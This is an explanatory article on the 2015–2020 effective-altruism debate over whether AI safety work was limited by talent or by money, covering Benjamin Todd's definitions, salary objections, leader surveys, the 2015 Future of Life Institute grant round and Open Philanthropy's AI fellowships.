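# The late-2010s claim that AI safety was constrained by talent rather than money

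## What the claim said, who made it and when

Between about 2015 and 2020, career advisers and organisation leaders in the effective altruism movement said that AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, had more money than it could spend on suitable people. The advisers called the field "talent constrained" or said it had a "talent gap", and concluded that a capable person should try to work on the problem before thinking of funding it. Some people who followed this advice applied for jobs and could not get them, which led to an argument about what the claim had meant.

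### The movement, its money and a very small field

Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In the early years they thought mostly about money. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, recalled in The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* that he had wanted a website to tell him where a donation would help the most people. The career most closely tied to the movement was earning to give, which meant taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. For example, a programmer might join a bank because it pays twice as much and give the difference to malaria charities.

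80,000 Hours began in Oxford in 2011 as a charity offering career advice to people with these aims. Benjamin Todd, its co-founder and chief executive, wrote the article that gave the claim about talent its usual form.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the movement's largest funder and became a major funder of AI safety. Karnofsky began developing it in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, according to his speaker biography in *Holden Karnofsky at EA Global Reconnect*. Most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation, Good Ventures, was giving away most of a multibillion-dollar fortune, as the Daily Herald reported. By 2015 they had given away little of that fortune. Todd estimated that Open Philanthropy was granting several tens of millions of dollars a year and might eventually give $8 billion.

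Spending on AI safety was tiny compared with these sums. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts it at $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Spending roughly doubled in 2015, to about $3.3 million. At the end of 2016 the largest technical group, MIRI, still had only seven research fellows, and the next largest, at Google DeepMind, had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers. The estimate covers only people who were explicitly trying to reduce the risk from machine superintelligence. It leaves out computer scientists who worked on checking and controlling software for other reasons, and its figures for company teams are rough guesses. Still, a field this small could change noticeably when a dozen people joined it or one rich donor took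 an interest.

### Todd's definition

Todd made the case in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, published on November 27, 2015. He wrote that effective altruists thought of doing good mainly as moving money to places that lacked it, which he called "one of the community's more serious mistakes". He argued that most of the causes they supported were held back more by a lack of people than of money. One of his examples was AI safety, where he knew of funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety researchers but doubted that enough existed.

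He addressed the article to readers who already believed they could do far more good than by giving cash to the world's poorest people. For anyone who thought cash transfers were the best option, he agreed that money was the main limit. He also made an exception for the campaign against factory farming, where charities had plenty of keen volunteers but no money to employ them.

His definition is more exact than the slogan. A cause is constrained by a particular kind of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would bring about much more progress than a sum of money equal to the worker's salary. A funding-constrained cause, by contrast, could achieve much more if it had more money.

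Suppose, to illustrate the test, that a researcher costs $100,000 a year and that each additional competent researcher produces ten units of progress. If the field's institutes have vacancies they cannot fill, they might spend another $100,000 from a donor on a conference and some computers, and get one unit. An additional researcher then produces ten times as much as the money, so the field is talent constrained. If six competent researchers are looking for work, the institutes can use the $100,000 to hire one of them and get ten units. The money then produces as much as an additional researcher, so the field is funding constrained.

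The test therefore measures how hard it is to turn money into people with the skill in question. Todd said that money can always be exchanged for talent at some rate, but that the rate is poor in a talent constrained cause because the employer would have to pay unusually high salaries or wait years for newcomers to train. He restated the definition for economists in terms of elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by one per cent. A cause is talent constrained when output responds much more strongly to the supply of people with the skill than to the funding needed to pay them at market rates. The two definitions are equivalent because one per cent more workers cost one per cent more in wages, so both compare additional workers with funding of equal value.

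A cause can be short of both money and people. It can also be what Todd called intractable, meaning that more of either would hardly help.

In this definition, X is a specific kind of talent, such as machine learning researchers or people who can run an office, rather than talent in general. The phrase "talent gap" left out the X, and a reader who saw only the phrase could easily suppose that any bright graduate would fill the gap.

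### A field, a set of organisations and a reader's career

Todd defined the term for causes, but he and others also applied it to organisations and, by implication, to what a reader ought to do with her life. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

The claim covers everyone who might do AI safety work or pay for it. By the end of 2016, that included company laboratories and universities as well as charities. The field as a whole could be short of researchers even if a particular charity was short of money.

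The claim about organisations covered the twenty or so charities, institutes and funders that effective altruists had set up or staffed. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, explains it with two imaginary employers of ten people each. One has $5 million a year but has failed for twelve months to find anyone suitable to hire. The other has less than $1 million, can barely cover its costs, and has had to turn away several good people who wrote to ask for work. The first is more talent constrained, the second is more funding constrained, and most real organisations are somewhere in between.

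Evidence about these employers only partly concerns AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) drew on a leader survey with 38 participants. Two came from MIRI, while others worked on animal welfare, global health or growing the movement itself. The sample left out the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, one of the main new academic groups. A year later, the survey included one person from DeepMind and one from OpenAI.

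In November 2018, Todd gave a different definition for organisations in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*. He called an organisation talent constrained if a person who could get a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. In 2015 he had compared the worker's contribution with her salary. He now compared it with what she could earn elsewhere and donate, which may be far more or far less. In a footnote he pointed out an awkward result of this definition. Suppose one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another needs a lead community organiser, neither is very short of money, and the two hires would be equally useful. The operating officer could probably earn far more in business than the community organiser could, so the second organisation would count as more talent constrained only because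 its candidates could earn less elsewhere.

Advice to an individual also depends on whether that person has the skill, which no survey of employers can show. In the earlier invented field with unfilled vacancies, where $100,000 buys one unit of progress, a person who can do the research adds ten units a year by doing it. To match that with donations, she would have to give $1 million a year, even if every additional $100,000 did as much good as the first. A person who cannot do the research adds nothing by applying, but he adds a fifth of a unit if he gives $20,000 a year. He should keep his job and donate, even though the field is as talent constrained for him as it is for her.

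In his 2015 article, Todd advised the movement as a whole to do less earning to give, but he still recommended it to people with an excellent fit for a very lucrative career, people unsure which cause to back, and people not prepared to commit enough to gain expertise in a talent gap. Some people picked up the headline claim without these conditions. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job* describes an applicant who had heard that there were talent gaps and concluded that a generally capable person would find it fairly easy to get a job at an effective-altruist organisation. The applicant was drawing a conclusion about their own prospects from a claim about employers, which neither of Todd's definitions supports.

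### From 2013 to 2020

Money had been scarce at the start. In 2020, Todd recalled that staff at 80,000 Hours first earned about £15,000 a year, so $100,000 would have paid four of them.

By the spring of 2013 people in the movement were already asking whether this was still true. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Talent or Money?* (2013) reproduced an exchange from a Facebook group in which someone had asked the staff of effective-altruist organisations whether they were shorter of talent or money. Nick Beckstead, a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered that they lacked very good people who could make progress on important problems without much management. He was more excited to find such a person than to hear of more money, but he would rather have had money than a smart and reliable person who could not set their own course. His claim was much narrower than the one that later circulated,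 and it specified the kind of talent that was lacking.

Todd later quoted a remark by Karnofsky as support from a senior figure. On a conference call about choosing a career for altruistic reasons, Karnofsky said that GiveWell seemed "a little bit money heavy and knowledge poor". He thought the bottleneck had more to do with finding people who knew how to get certain things done, and that money could not buy all of that in proportion. Todd dated the call to 2013, but *Conference Call on Altruistic Career Choice* (Karnofsky, 2014) dates it to January 23, 2014.

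GiveWell had reason to think money was plentiful at the time. According to 80,000 Hours' *Interview with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell*, it had directed more than $9.5 million to its recommended charities in 2012, a sum that had been roughly doubling every year, and had recently formed a partnership with Good Ventures. Karnofsky was speaking of GiveWell and effective altruism in general, and the passage Todd quoted does not mention AI safety. He also said that the imbalance might be temporary, and in his written summary of the call he disclaimed any expertise in career choice. The remark is good evidence that the movement's best-informed grantmaker felt short of people before 2015, but very weak evidence about the supply of AI safety researchers.

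From Todd's article onward the main events ran as follows.

- November 2015: Todd published the article on talent gaps.
- August 2016: 80,000 Hours surveyed 16 organisations about hiring and money, and released the answers the following March in 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017).
- August 2017: 80,000 Hours ran a longer survey, mostly at a forum for the movement's leaders in Oakland, California, and published it that November. Around the same time it was putting out articles that applied the idea to particular kinds of work. agent18, in *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a critical review, lists an appeal for AI strategists from June 2017 and a piece on operations managers from March 2018.
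- June 2018: The leaders answered most of the same questions again. The results appeared in October as 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), and a dispute began over the large sums that leaders said their recent hires were worth, and over why, if so, they were not hiring faster.
- November 2018: Todd published his list of misconceptions about talent gaps.
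- Early 2019: Unsuccessful applicants described their job searches on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and others there argued over who or what was to blame.
- April 2019: 80,000 Hours put correction notices at the top of the 2015 article and of the 2017 and 2018 surveys. Later that year participants in the leaders' forum took part in one more survey.
- November 2020: Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, restated the position. Todd now said that the movement had passed from needing money, through needing talented people, to needing specific skills and the capacity to absorb newcomers.

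That last item adds a limit besides money and talent, an entry bottleneck. Organisations can assess, train, manage and trust only so many new people at a time, however many capable ones apply. In June 2021 an editor of the EA Forum renamed its reference entry on the subject "Constraints on effective altruism". The revised entry lists talent and funding alongside entrepreneurship, vetting (judging whether an applicant or project is good enough to back), tolerance for risk and the ability to coordinate.

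## The 2015 argument for talent over money, and the objection about pay

Three months before Todd's article, effective altruists had been arguing about how many of them should earn to give. 80,000 Hours had asked its staff what share of altruistic graduates from good universities should plan on it for the long term, and the median answer was 15%. Wildeford (2015), in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give*, suggested 50% for the movement as a whole, and perhaps as much as 80%. (Hurford was his surname at the time.)

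He started from the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. It had two full-time staff and could use another $5 million, or $2.5 million for each of them. People earning to give donated about $9,500 a year on average, so it would take 263 of them to match one employee. GiveDirectly, which hands cash to poor households, gave a much lower figure. On the most cautious numbers it could use $40,000 per employee, and a donor giving $56,000 would cover 1.4 employees. (Wildeford turned this into a share of 29%, but one donor for every 1.4 workers is 42%.)

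Todd answered in his article for 80,000 Hours that GiveWell had picked the Against Malaria Foundation because it needed a lot of money and very few people. Anyone who took GiveWell itself or the Future of Humanity Institute as the example could conclude that nearly everyone should work directly on the problems. Since examples chosen this way can support either side, he needed a more general argument.

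### Why Todd thought people were scarcer than money

Todd began with the movement's history. GiveWell had asked how to spend money well, several other early groups existed to raise money for effective charities, and many members had joined through them. People who look for causes that need money will find them. Todd doubted that the founders would have arrived at the same list of causes if they had instead asked which job would let a talented young person do the most good. A donor can hardly buy better relations between America and China, for example, but a young person can join the foreign service. He also mentioned energy policy, scientific research, better government, and businesses that serve the poor. Such fields tend to need unusual skills, new ideas or leadership, which are hard for an outsider to buy.

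This part is mostly conjecture. Todd said only that these fields looked promising and that the movement had hardly studied them. The history shows how donors could have overlooked a shortage of people, but not that one existed.

Todd drew his evidence from the causes the movement already backed, mostly through conversations. GiveWell had said it would recommend another charity that met its criteria, and the recommendation would bring that charity tens of millions of dollars. In global health, people who could found and run such a charity were therefore scarcer than the money to pay for it. Most of the groups building the movement said they struggled more with hiring than with fundraising, and that they would often have turned down a large donation to get one more person who fitted well. Todd had heard something similar from people who wanted to fund AI safety. These employers and funders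 knew their own vacancies and budgets, but they were a poor source on how many capable people were looking for work. Todd also cited a survey in which 15 leaders listed the skills they most needed, but the answers don't show how much money they would have given up to hire people with those skills.

The closest thing to a measurement came from biomedical research, where 80,000 Hours had asked four professors how much annual funding they would trade for an "especially good researcher". The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two were in the millions. Todd admitted many complications. One is that the professors were valuing exceptional researchers rather than the next one available to hire. Todd wrote in the same article that many researchers could not get academic posts for lack of money, so a donor could have bought more research by ordinary scientists.

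In the 2020 interview by Koehler and colleagues, Todd explained how such large values could arise. Universities often pay researchers the same even when one produces several times as many papers as another. The employer gets the extra papers at no extra cost, so each additional researcher that productive is a bargain. On this account, the high value of the best researchers depends partly on how universities set pay.

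Todd expected the imbalance to grow, because large sums that donors had already set aside would reach charities faster than new workers could. He based this forecast on his own estimates and on what Karnofsky had said about future grants. He called his reasons for expecting the imbalance to last in the long run more speculative and told readers they could skip them. One was that the movement had a good record of attracting rich outsiders, and its ideas appealed to people in finance and technology who could earn a great deal. Another was that money is fungible, meaning that one donor's dollar is as useful as another's, so almost anyone can fill a funding gap once somebody identifies it. But it takes years to find people who work well together and whom a funder trusts.

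Todd allowed two large exceptions, cash transfers and factory farming. He conceded that, because of cash transfers, international development was short of funds as well as founders. On factory farming, he accepted the view of Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators that money was scarcer than talent. But he thought someone who could lead the movement might still be worth more than a donor, and that talent could become the scarcer resource if meat substitutes turned out to be the best approach, since companies and universities could develop them.

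He also gave three reasons for a movement to concentrate on money. Anyone can fill a funding gap, so research into where to donate is useful to everybody, while a shortage of economists matters only to people who could become economists. Donors can test their results more easily, by paying for a programme, measuring the outcome in a randomised trial and then paying for more of the same. Somebody who wants to devote 30% of her resources to others can give away 30% of her income, but few employers will employ her for 30% of the week. Todd agreed that these were good reasons for a young movement to start with money, but he thought this one had reached the point where its most committed members should do something else.

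### Why not pay more?

An employer who can't fill a job at one salary can offer a higher one. Vipul Naik raised this point in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations* in March 2014, more than a year before Todd's article, and said that comments by Todd and another person had inspired him to write about it. Naik (2014) asked why an organisation that would give up a fortune to get a star doesn't offer the star that fortune.

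Naik considered five answers. The organisation might not have the money, in which case he thought "talent-constrained" was the wrong term for its problem. The people it wanted might not exist. He found this unconvincing, because top candidates can see what an organisation usually pays and may never apply, and wanting someone who doesn't exist is wishful thinking. The organisation might want people who would work for little, as a sign that they cared about the cause. It might fear resentment if some staff earned far more than others. Finally, its managers and donors might irrationally dislike high salaries and abandon a charity that paid its chief executive $300,000.

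MIRI's chief executive at the time replied below Naik's post. He gave most weight to resentment among staff, then to the dislike of high salaries, and then to a real lack of people. He said he had repeatedly resisted higher salaries himself, and in retrospect he thought his board had been right in two cases to be less timid. He also worried that donors in the movement preferred "martyr-ish" pay. But he did not think money would have produced many more researchers, because nobody was training people for MIRI's kind of work and he did not know what other good candidates would look like. One of his best hires had no publications and had learned the relevant logic only a few months earlier.

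Another commenter argued that equal pay makes sense even if nobody cares about fairness. A worker has a lowest salary she would accept, the employer has a highest salary it would pay, and they settle in between. Workers can hide their limit more easily than an organisation can. Once the staff learn that one of them earns $150,000, similarly qualified colleagues know they can ask for more, so the employer loses money on every later negotiation.

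In his own brief reply in 2015, Todd said that labour and capital are not perfect substitutes, that labour comes in many types, and that some skills take a long time to learn. Imperfect substitution explains why computers and a conference can't do a researcher's work, but not why the same money can't hire a researcher, which was Naik's question. Slow training does explain that for a while. If a skill takes five years to learn, doubling the salary produces no newly trained people for five years, and meanwhile employers bid against one another for the few who already have it.

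Higher pay might still attract trained people from neighbouring fields. Todd addressed this in a footnote, which he called especially uncertain. If a donor pays ordinary computer scientists, who don't care about threats to humanity's survival, to study the dangers of AI, she can't tell from day to day whether they are making progress, and they can't easily guess which questions she would find important. On this argument, only people who already care about the subject are worth hiring, however able the others are. When she runs out of them, she must either stop funding work that is hard to monitor or pay "much, much more" to keep everyone's incentives in line. This is a better answer to Naik, but it applies only to the extent that outsiders work badly on problems they did not choose.

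### What leaders said in 2017, and what one estimate implies

In its 2017 leader survey, 80,000 Hours asked only the participants who had answered 4 or 5 on the previous question what they would do if they tried to spend more money on attracting talent, whether they would raise salaries, and what might go wrong. The published results include sixteen of their replies.

The replies varied widely. One leader knew of nothing reasonable that money could do, because qualified people "just don't really exist". Another thought suitable people did exist, but that it was difficult to train them and come to trust them. Several would have spent the money on training programmes, fellowships, recruiters or bounties for referrals. One said salaries had not been the bottleneck, and others wanted to raise them but faced institutional limits or earlier commitments. About a third worried that existing staff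 would resent a better-paid newcomer unless they got a rise too. One leader added that high salaries can make an organisation look worse to donors and would do little to attract the best candidates, who "are also the most altruistic ones".

Only one of the leaders who replied gave numbers. This leader guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by about 10%, because it would change the decision of one candidate in ten. Existing staff might also become 5 to 10% more productive and be more likely to stay. But everyone would probably have to get the rise, so total costs would go up by about 30%.

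A hypothetical organisation with ten staff on $60,000 each and other costs of $400,000 has a budget of $1 million. A 50% rise for everyone adds $300,000, which matches the leader's 30%. If hiring stays 10% higher for long enough for the staff to grow by 10%, and an additional person costs only her salary, the organisation gains an eleventh employee on $90,000. Including the rise for the other ten, the extra hire costs $390,000 a year, or six and a half times the old salary.

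The first year looks much worse, because the rises start at once and the additional people arrive slowly. If the organisation normally hires two people a year, it now hires 2.2. It spends $300,000 on rises and $18,000 on wages for the extra fifth of a person, or about $1.6 million per additional hire. But if the ten existing staff do become 5 to 10% more productive, that adds the equivalent of another half to one worker. In the long run, the $390,000 then buys the work of one and a half to two people, at $195,000 to $260,000 each.

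The general rule is simple. If everyone earns the same salary *w*, and *e* is the percentage by which the staff grows when salaries rise by one per cent, then for small changes

$$\text{cost of one more worker} = w\left(1+\frac{1}{e}\right)$$

The leader's guess makes *e* equal to 0.2, and the formula gives six times the salary. (The worked example gives slightly more because a 50% rise is not a small change.) In its 2018 list of misconceptions, 80,000 Hours used a milder example, in which ten equally paid staff all get a 10% rise to attract one more person, who effectively costs double the old salary. In that example *e* is 1, so candidates respond to pay five times as strongly as the leader thought they did. 80,000 Hours also warned that high salaries can attract people for the wrong reasons, but said that an employer short of people for a particular role should seriously consider paying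 more.

Whether to pay more therefore depends on what one more colleague is worth to the employer. Leaving aside any gain in productivity, an employer with these costs should give everyone the rise if he values another good researcher at $500,000 a year, but not if he values her at $150,000. In the second case he can still truthfully call his organisation talent constrained in Todd's sense, because a suitable person willing to work for $60,000 would be worth two and a half times her salary. Naik's objection is strongest against leaders who value additional staff very highly but don't raise salaries. The estimate is one person's guess, and none of the sixteen replies describes an employer who raised salaries and recorded how applications changed.

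### Money that finds and trains people

Raising salaries is only one way to use money to get more staff. A commenter in *How important is marginal earning to give?*, a May 2015 discussion, pointed out that if very few people have the necessary skills, donations can pay to train more people, as MIRI was doing with its summer fellows.

Someone who recruited for MIRI made the case at greater length that August, in the discussion below Wildeford's post. An 80,000 Hours staff member had proposed dividing the world's problems into those short of funding and those short of talent, and the recruiter objected that the two shortages were closely linked. He asked whether MIRI would be short of talent or of money if it wanted a world-class researcher for $50,000 a year and couldn't find one. MIRI had recently begun to pay more than that, but still far less than industry did. With reliable funding, he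 could have run seminars at Berkeley and Stanford, brought in visiting professors, and hired researchers whose main job was to get other people interested in the work. MIRI was having more trouble finding excellent mathematicians than raising money, but he thought more money would make them "much, much easier" to find. This does not make MIRI funding constrained by Todd's definition, because a sum equal to one salary might still have bought very little. But a large donor who could promise money for several years was in a different position from someone who could give $20,000.

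In May 2019 Jon Behar, who worked in the movement and acknowledged that he stood to gain if it paid better, tried to settle the question using ordinary labour economics. He proposed calling an organisation talent constrained only if it could not fairly easily hire the people it needed "despite offering competitive compensation". An employer would first compare its pay with what candidates could earn elsewhere. If it already paid well and still couldn't fill its jobs, it had a recruiting problem and should spend more on finding people. If it could not afford better pay or more recruiting, it had a funding problem. Behar suspected that many talent gaps were really funding problems.

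He also offered an explanation for why employers complained of a shortage while well-qualified graduates couldn't find work. Low pay does little to put off a graduate with no children, no mortgage and no better offer. An experienced manager may have all three, and could be giving up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Graduates may also care more about the status of the job and about belonging to the group. So a low salary leaves an employer with plenty of beginners and few people who can manage. If a good candidate could earn $75,000 at another charity or $150,000 in business, Behar would have offered about $100,000 to attract people undecided between the two.

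A commenter objected that people who badly want these jobs will take them at 60% of the market rate as readily as at 90%, so raising pay would attract hardly anyone new. Behar replied that this was true of some people, but that others with the same ability and commitment had student debts or parents to support. An 80,000 Hours staff member added that the best-paying organisations now offered beginners about $50,000 to $80,000 in expensive cities, which was as much as comparable charities paid or more.

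Behar knew he had very little data. He wanted the next leader survey to ask employers how hard it was to fill jobs, and how their pay compared with what their staff could earn in the open market, at other charities and at other effective-altruist organisations. It would also ask whether they planned to offer newcomers more than existing staff in similar roles, and whether higher salaries, more recruiting, more publicity or better access to candidates would help most. Separate answers for junior and senior jobs would have tested his explanation, because if it was right, the pay gap should be widest for the jobs that are hardest to fill.

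The complaint about experienced people has lasted. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* draws on interviews with senior people in AI assurance, the work of checking that AI systems are safe and reliable. They wanted at least two years of secure funding, a role that would impress later employers, and pay that was reasonable compared with what they could get elsewhere. Funders could offer all this to their own staff, but the organisations they funded often could not.

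### One movement, several shortages

Other critics accepted that some employers were short of people but disputed that effective altruism as a whole was. *"EA" doesn't have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps* (Spartz, 2018), published that May, gave rough estimates for four parts of the movement.

| Cause | Additional people wanted | Additional money wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | about 10 | about $86 million |
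| Animal welfare | 100 or more | depends on whether the donor agrees with the main funder |
| AI | about 50 | little |
| Groups serving the movement itself | about 20 | depends on whether the donor agrees with the main funder |

It would take 1,720 people each giving $50,000 a year to supply the $86 million for global poverty. Spartz was not very confident in her numbers, especially the one for AI, but she was confident that the causes differed.

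Spartz and Todd were measuring different things, which is why her figures for poverty seem to contradict his listing of international development among the causes shorter of talent. Spartz counted how many people the charities could use, and about four of her ten were founders of new charities. Todd asked how much one more person would add. Each founder can add a lot even if a cause needs only four, but those openings don't help the thousands of readers who could donate but could not found a charity.

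The two do differ on animal welfare, most likely because the facts had changed. A commenter on Spartz's post quoted a September 2017 interview with Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for farm animals. Bollard said that money had been the main limit until Open Philanthropy and other large donors arrived, about eighteen months or two years earlier, and that talent was now the bigger gap. Another commenter suspected that money was still the underlying problem, because most animal charities paid badly even by charity standards.

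Todd replied to Spartz that each cause did have its own needs, and that it was clearer to name the kind of talent needed. AI safety, for instance, badly needed people with deep expertise in machine learning, while global poverty did not. When he and his colleagues called the whole movement talent constrained, they meant that, given the causes they thought most important, its members could usually do more good through their work than through their donations. The general claim therefore depended on 80,000 Hours' ranking of causes, and a reader who put global poverty first had no reason to accept it.

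Spartz agreed with Todd about AI. She thought almost every part of the field was well funded and that some projects were turning large donors away. One commenter named an exception, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which worked on AI among other dangers and was short of money. Another pointed out that 50 vacancies would be an enormous gap if the whole field employed only about 50 people.

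## Grant rounds, fellowships and budgets in AI safety

Todd's 2015 article for 80,000 Hours has only one paragraph on AI safety. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which, according to Todd, was what it judged the remaining high-quality proposals needed. The Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had won large academic grants, but might not find talented researchers for all the posts. Todd also cited unnamed billionaires who saw too few researchers to fund. He thought higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested in the work.

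He also mentioned funders who doubted that anyone could make progress on the problem, and wanted someone to show that it was possible before they paid for more research. These funders would withhold money even if hundreds of researchers were looking for jobs.

The grant round is the better evidence because the people who ran and funded it wrote down what happened. Outsiders can't check what the billionaires thought, and the unfilled posts were only predicted.

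### The 2015 Future of Life Institute round

Musk made his gift in January 2015, after an FLI conference in Puerto Rico, and FLI set aside about $6 million of it for a first competition. Initial applications of 300 to 1,000 words were due March 1. At the end of March, FLI's president, Tegmark (2015), reported in *AI grant results* that FLI had received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals. On July 1 FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over up to three years, according to Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*.

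About one applicant in eight won a grant, and the winners received 7% of the total requested. The $93 million in unmet requests is only weak evidence against Todd's claim, because it takes little effort to write 1,000 words and ask for $300,000. FLI would have produced the same figures if it had run out of money with a hundred excellent projects still unfunded, or if only 37 of the 300 had been any good. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how good the best rejected proposals were.

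GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who was advising it. They concluded that with $6 million, FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals. Open Philanthropy therefore promised at least $1 million, sent staff to the review panel's meeting in late June, and settled on $1,186,000, which was enough for FLI to fund every proposal the panel had put among the strongest. Todd reported this fairly. The round was short of money in the spring, but by July any further money would have gone to proposals the panel thought weaker.

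The sum is still a poor measure of how much good research was available. Musk's money had to be spent evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so FLI could not use all of it if it funded any one-year or two-year projects. Part of Open Philanthropy's grant went to working around this rule. FLI had also told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering withdrawing because so little money was hardly worth the effort. They stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was part of the reason. A count of the good proposals left in June leaves out any applicants whom small grants had already put off.

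However, there were fewer very strong proposals than FLI, after polling its reviewers, had led Open Philanthropy to expect. $4 million of Musk's gift was also still in reserve for whichever areas turned out to be most promising. FLI had fixed the size of the round before it knew how many good proposals it would get, so promising projects could lack money in May while much of Musk's gift was unspent.

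Open Philanthropy reviewed the projects about a year and a half after they began. It thought about eight of the 37 had been below the bar for funding when it decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. If all eight depended on the extra grant, they cost about $150,000 each, though FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting the others. Many of the 37 projects had budgets averaging around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

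One winner was AI Impacts, the small research project that later published the estimates of spending in the field. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, announced $49,310 from the round and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, enough to fund a part-time researcher until September 2016 and some workshop and website expenses. This modest sum paid directly for research time, which should be difficult in a field constrained by talent.

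But Open Philanthropy was not very excited about the winners as a group. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the round before becoming Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, picked out four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Another eight grants had gone to effective altruists who would probably have done something similar without the money. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers who described their existing work as AI safety and then carried on as before. Todd had raised the same concern about hiring people who don't care about the problem. Open Philanthropy said it had not studied the projects in depth. Still, if it was keen on only thirteen of the winners, it probably would not have been keen on many of the 260 or so unsuccessful applications. The field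 could have used a few million dollars more than FLI had allotted, but far less than $93 million.

### Seven fellows from more than 180 applicants

In 2018 Open Philanthropy began to support doctoral students in machine learning directly. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists seven fellows, chosen from more than 180 applicants. The five-year cost was first given as $1,135,000, in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, and later as $1,245,000, because tuition fees and exchange rates were uncertain. The first figure works out to about $32,000 per fellow per year.

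Only 4% of fellowship applicants succeeded, a third of the rate in the FLI round. A lack of money is an unlikely explanation, since Open Philanthropy could easily have afforded a larger class and chose not to have one. Seven more fellows would have cost about $1.1 million more, and by early 2019 Open Philanthropy had given more than $110 million to work on AI risks, as Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* reported. Half of that was a single $55 million grant for a policy centre at Georgetown University.

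Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* lists eight fellows. The number of applicants then doubled, according to Open Philanthropy's records for 2020 and 2021.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Success rate | Support over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | about 4% | $1.1–1.2 million |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | about 5% | $2.3 million |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | about 3% | $2.3 million |
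| 2021 | 397 | 4 | 1% | $1.0 million |

Applications doubled, but the class of 2021 was the smallest of the four. A rich funder would probably have added places if it had been turning away good candidates for lack of them. Either most of the additional applicants were not what Open Philanthropy wanted, or something other than money, such as the time of the staff who chose the fellows, kept the programme small.

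These figures don't show that the roughly 170 applicants rejected in 2018 were weak. Open Philanthropy chose fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to their research. A brilliant student who lacked only that interest was part of the talent available to machine learning, but not yet to AI safety. Open Philanthropy did not publish how many of the rejected students it would have supported with twice the budget, and no second funder tested this by supporting more of them, as one had in the FLI round. Rejected students could also finish their doctorates with other funding, so a rejection did not necessarily mean that the field lost a researcher.

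### How much the field spent, and on how many people

Musk's gift was about three times what the whole field spent in 2015. AI Impacts put spending at $6.6 million in 2016, twice the previous year's figure, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme explicitly about AI safety, but most were very small. At the end of that year, MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had between 11 and 14 full-time safety researchers, if the estimate means, as it seems to, that OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5 each.

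Spending probably grew faster than the number of researchers. AI Impacts assumed that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing, and several important people had recently left charities and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI. When a poorly paid researcher made this move, estimated spending could rise by roughly ten times his old cost, even though the field had gained no researchers.

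Researchers also took time to spend their grants. The estimate assumed that the FLI winners had spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their money in 2016, partly because money takes months to get through a university's bureaucracy. A large gap between what donors had promised and what researchers had spent therefore does not by itself show that people were scarce. AI Impacts saw risks in both hiring and funding. It warned that spending in 2017 would fall short if the new academic centres hired slowly, and that there was a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when several academic grants would end.

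### What the funders and MIRI said limited them

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that AI would be a major priority. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that his senior staff's time was scarcer than money, a limit that Todd's paragraph doesn't mention. He saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones his staff could investigate and recommend without much work, and wasn't sure he would find any very large ones that year. But he believed that some existing organisations had substantial room for more funding. A researcher who was ready to work could therefore be held up, even when money was available, until someone at Open Philanthropy had time to read the proposal.

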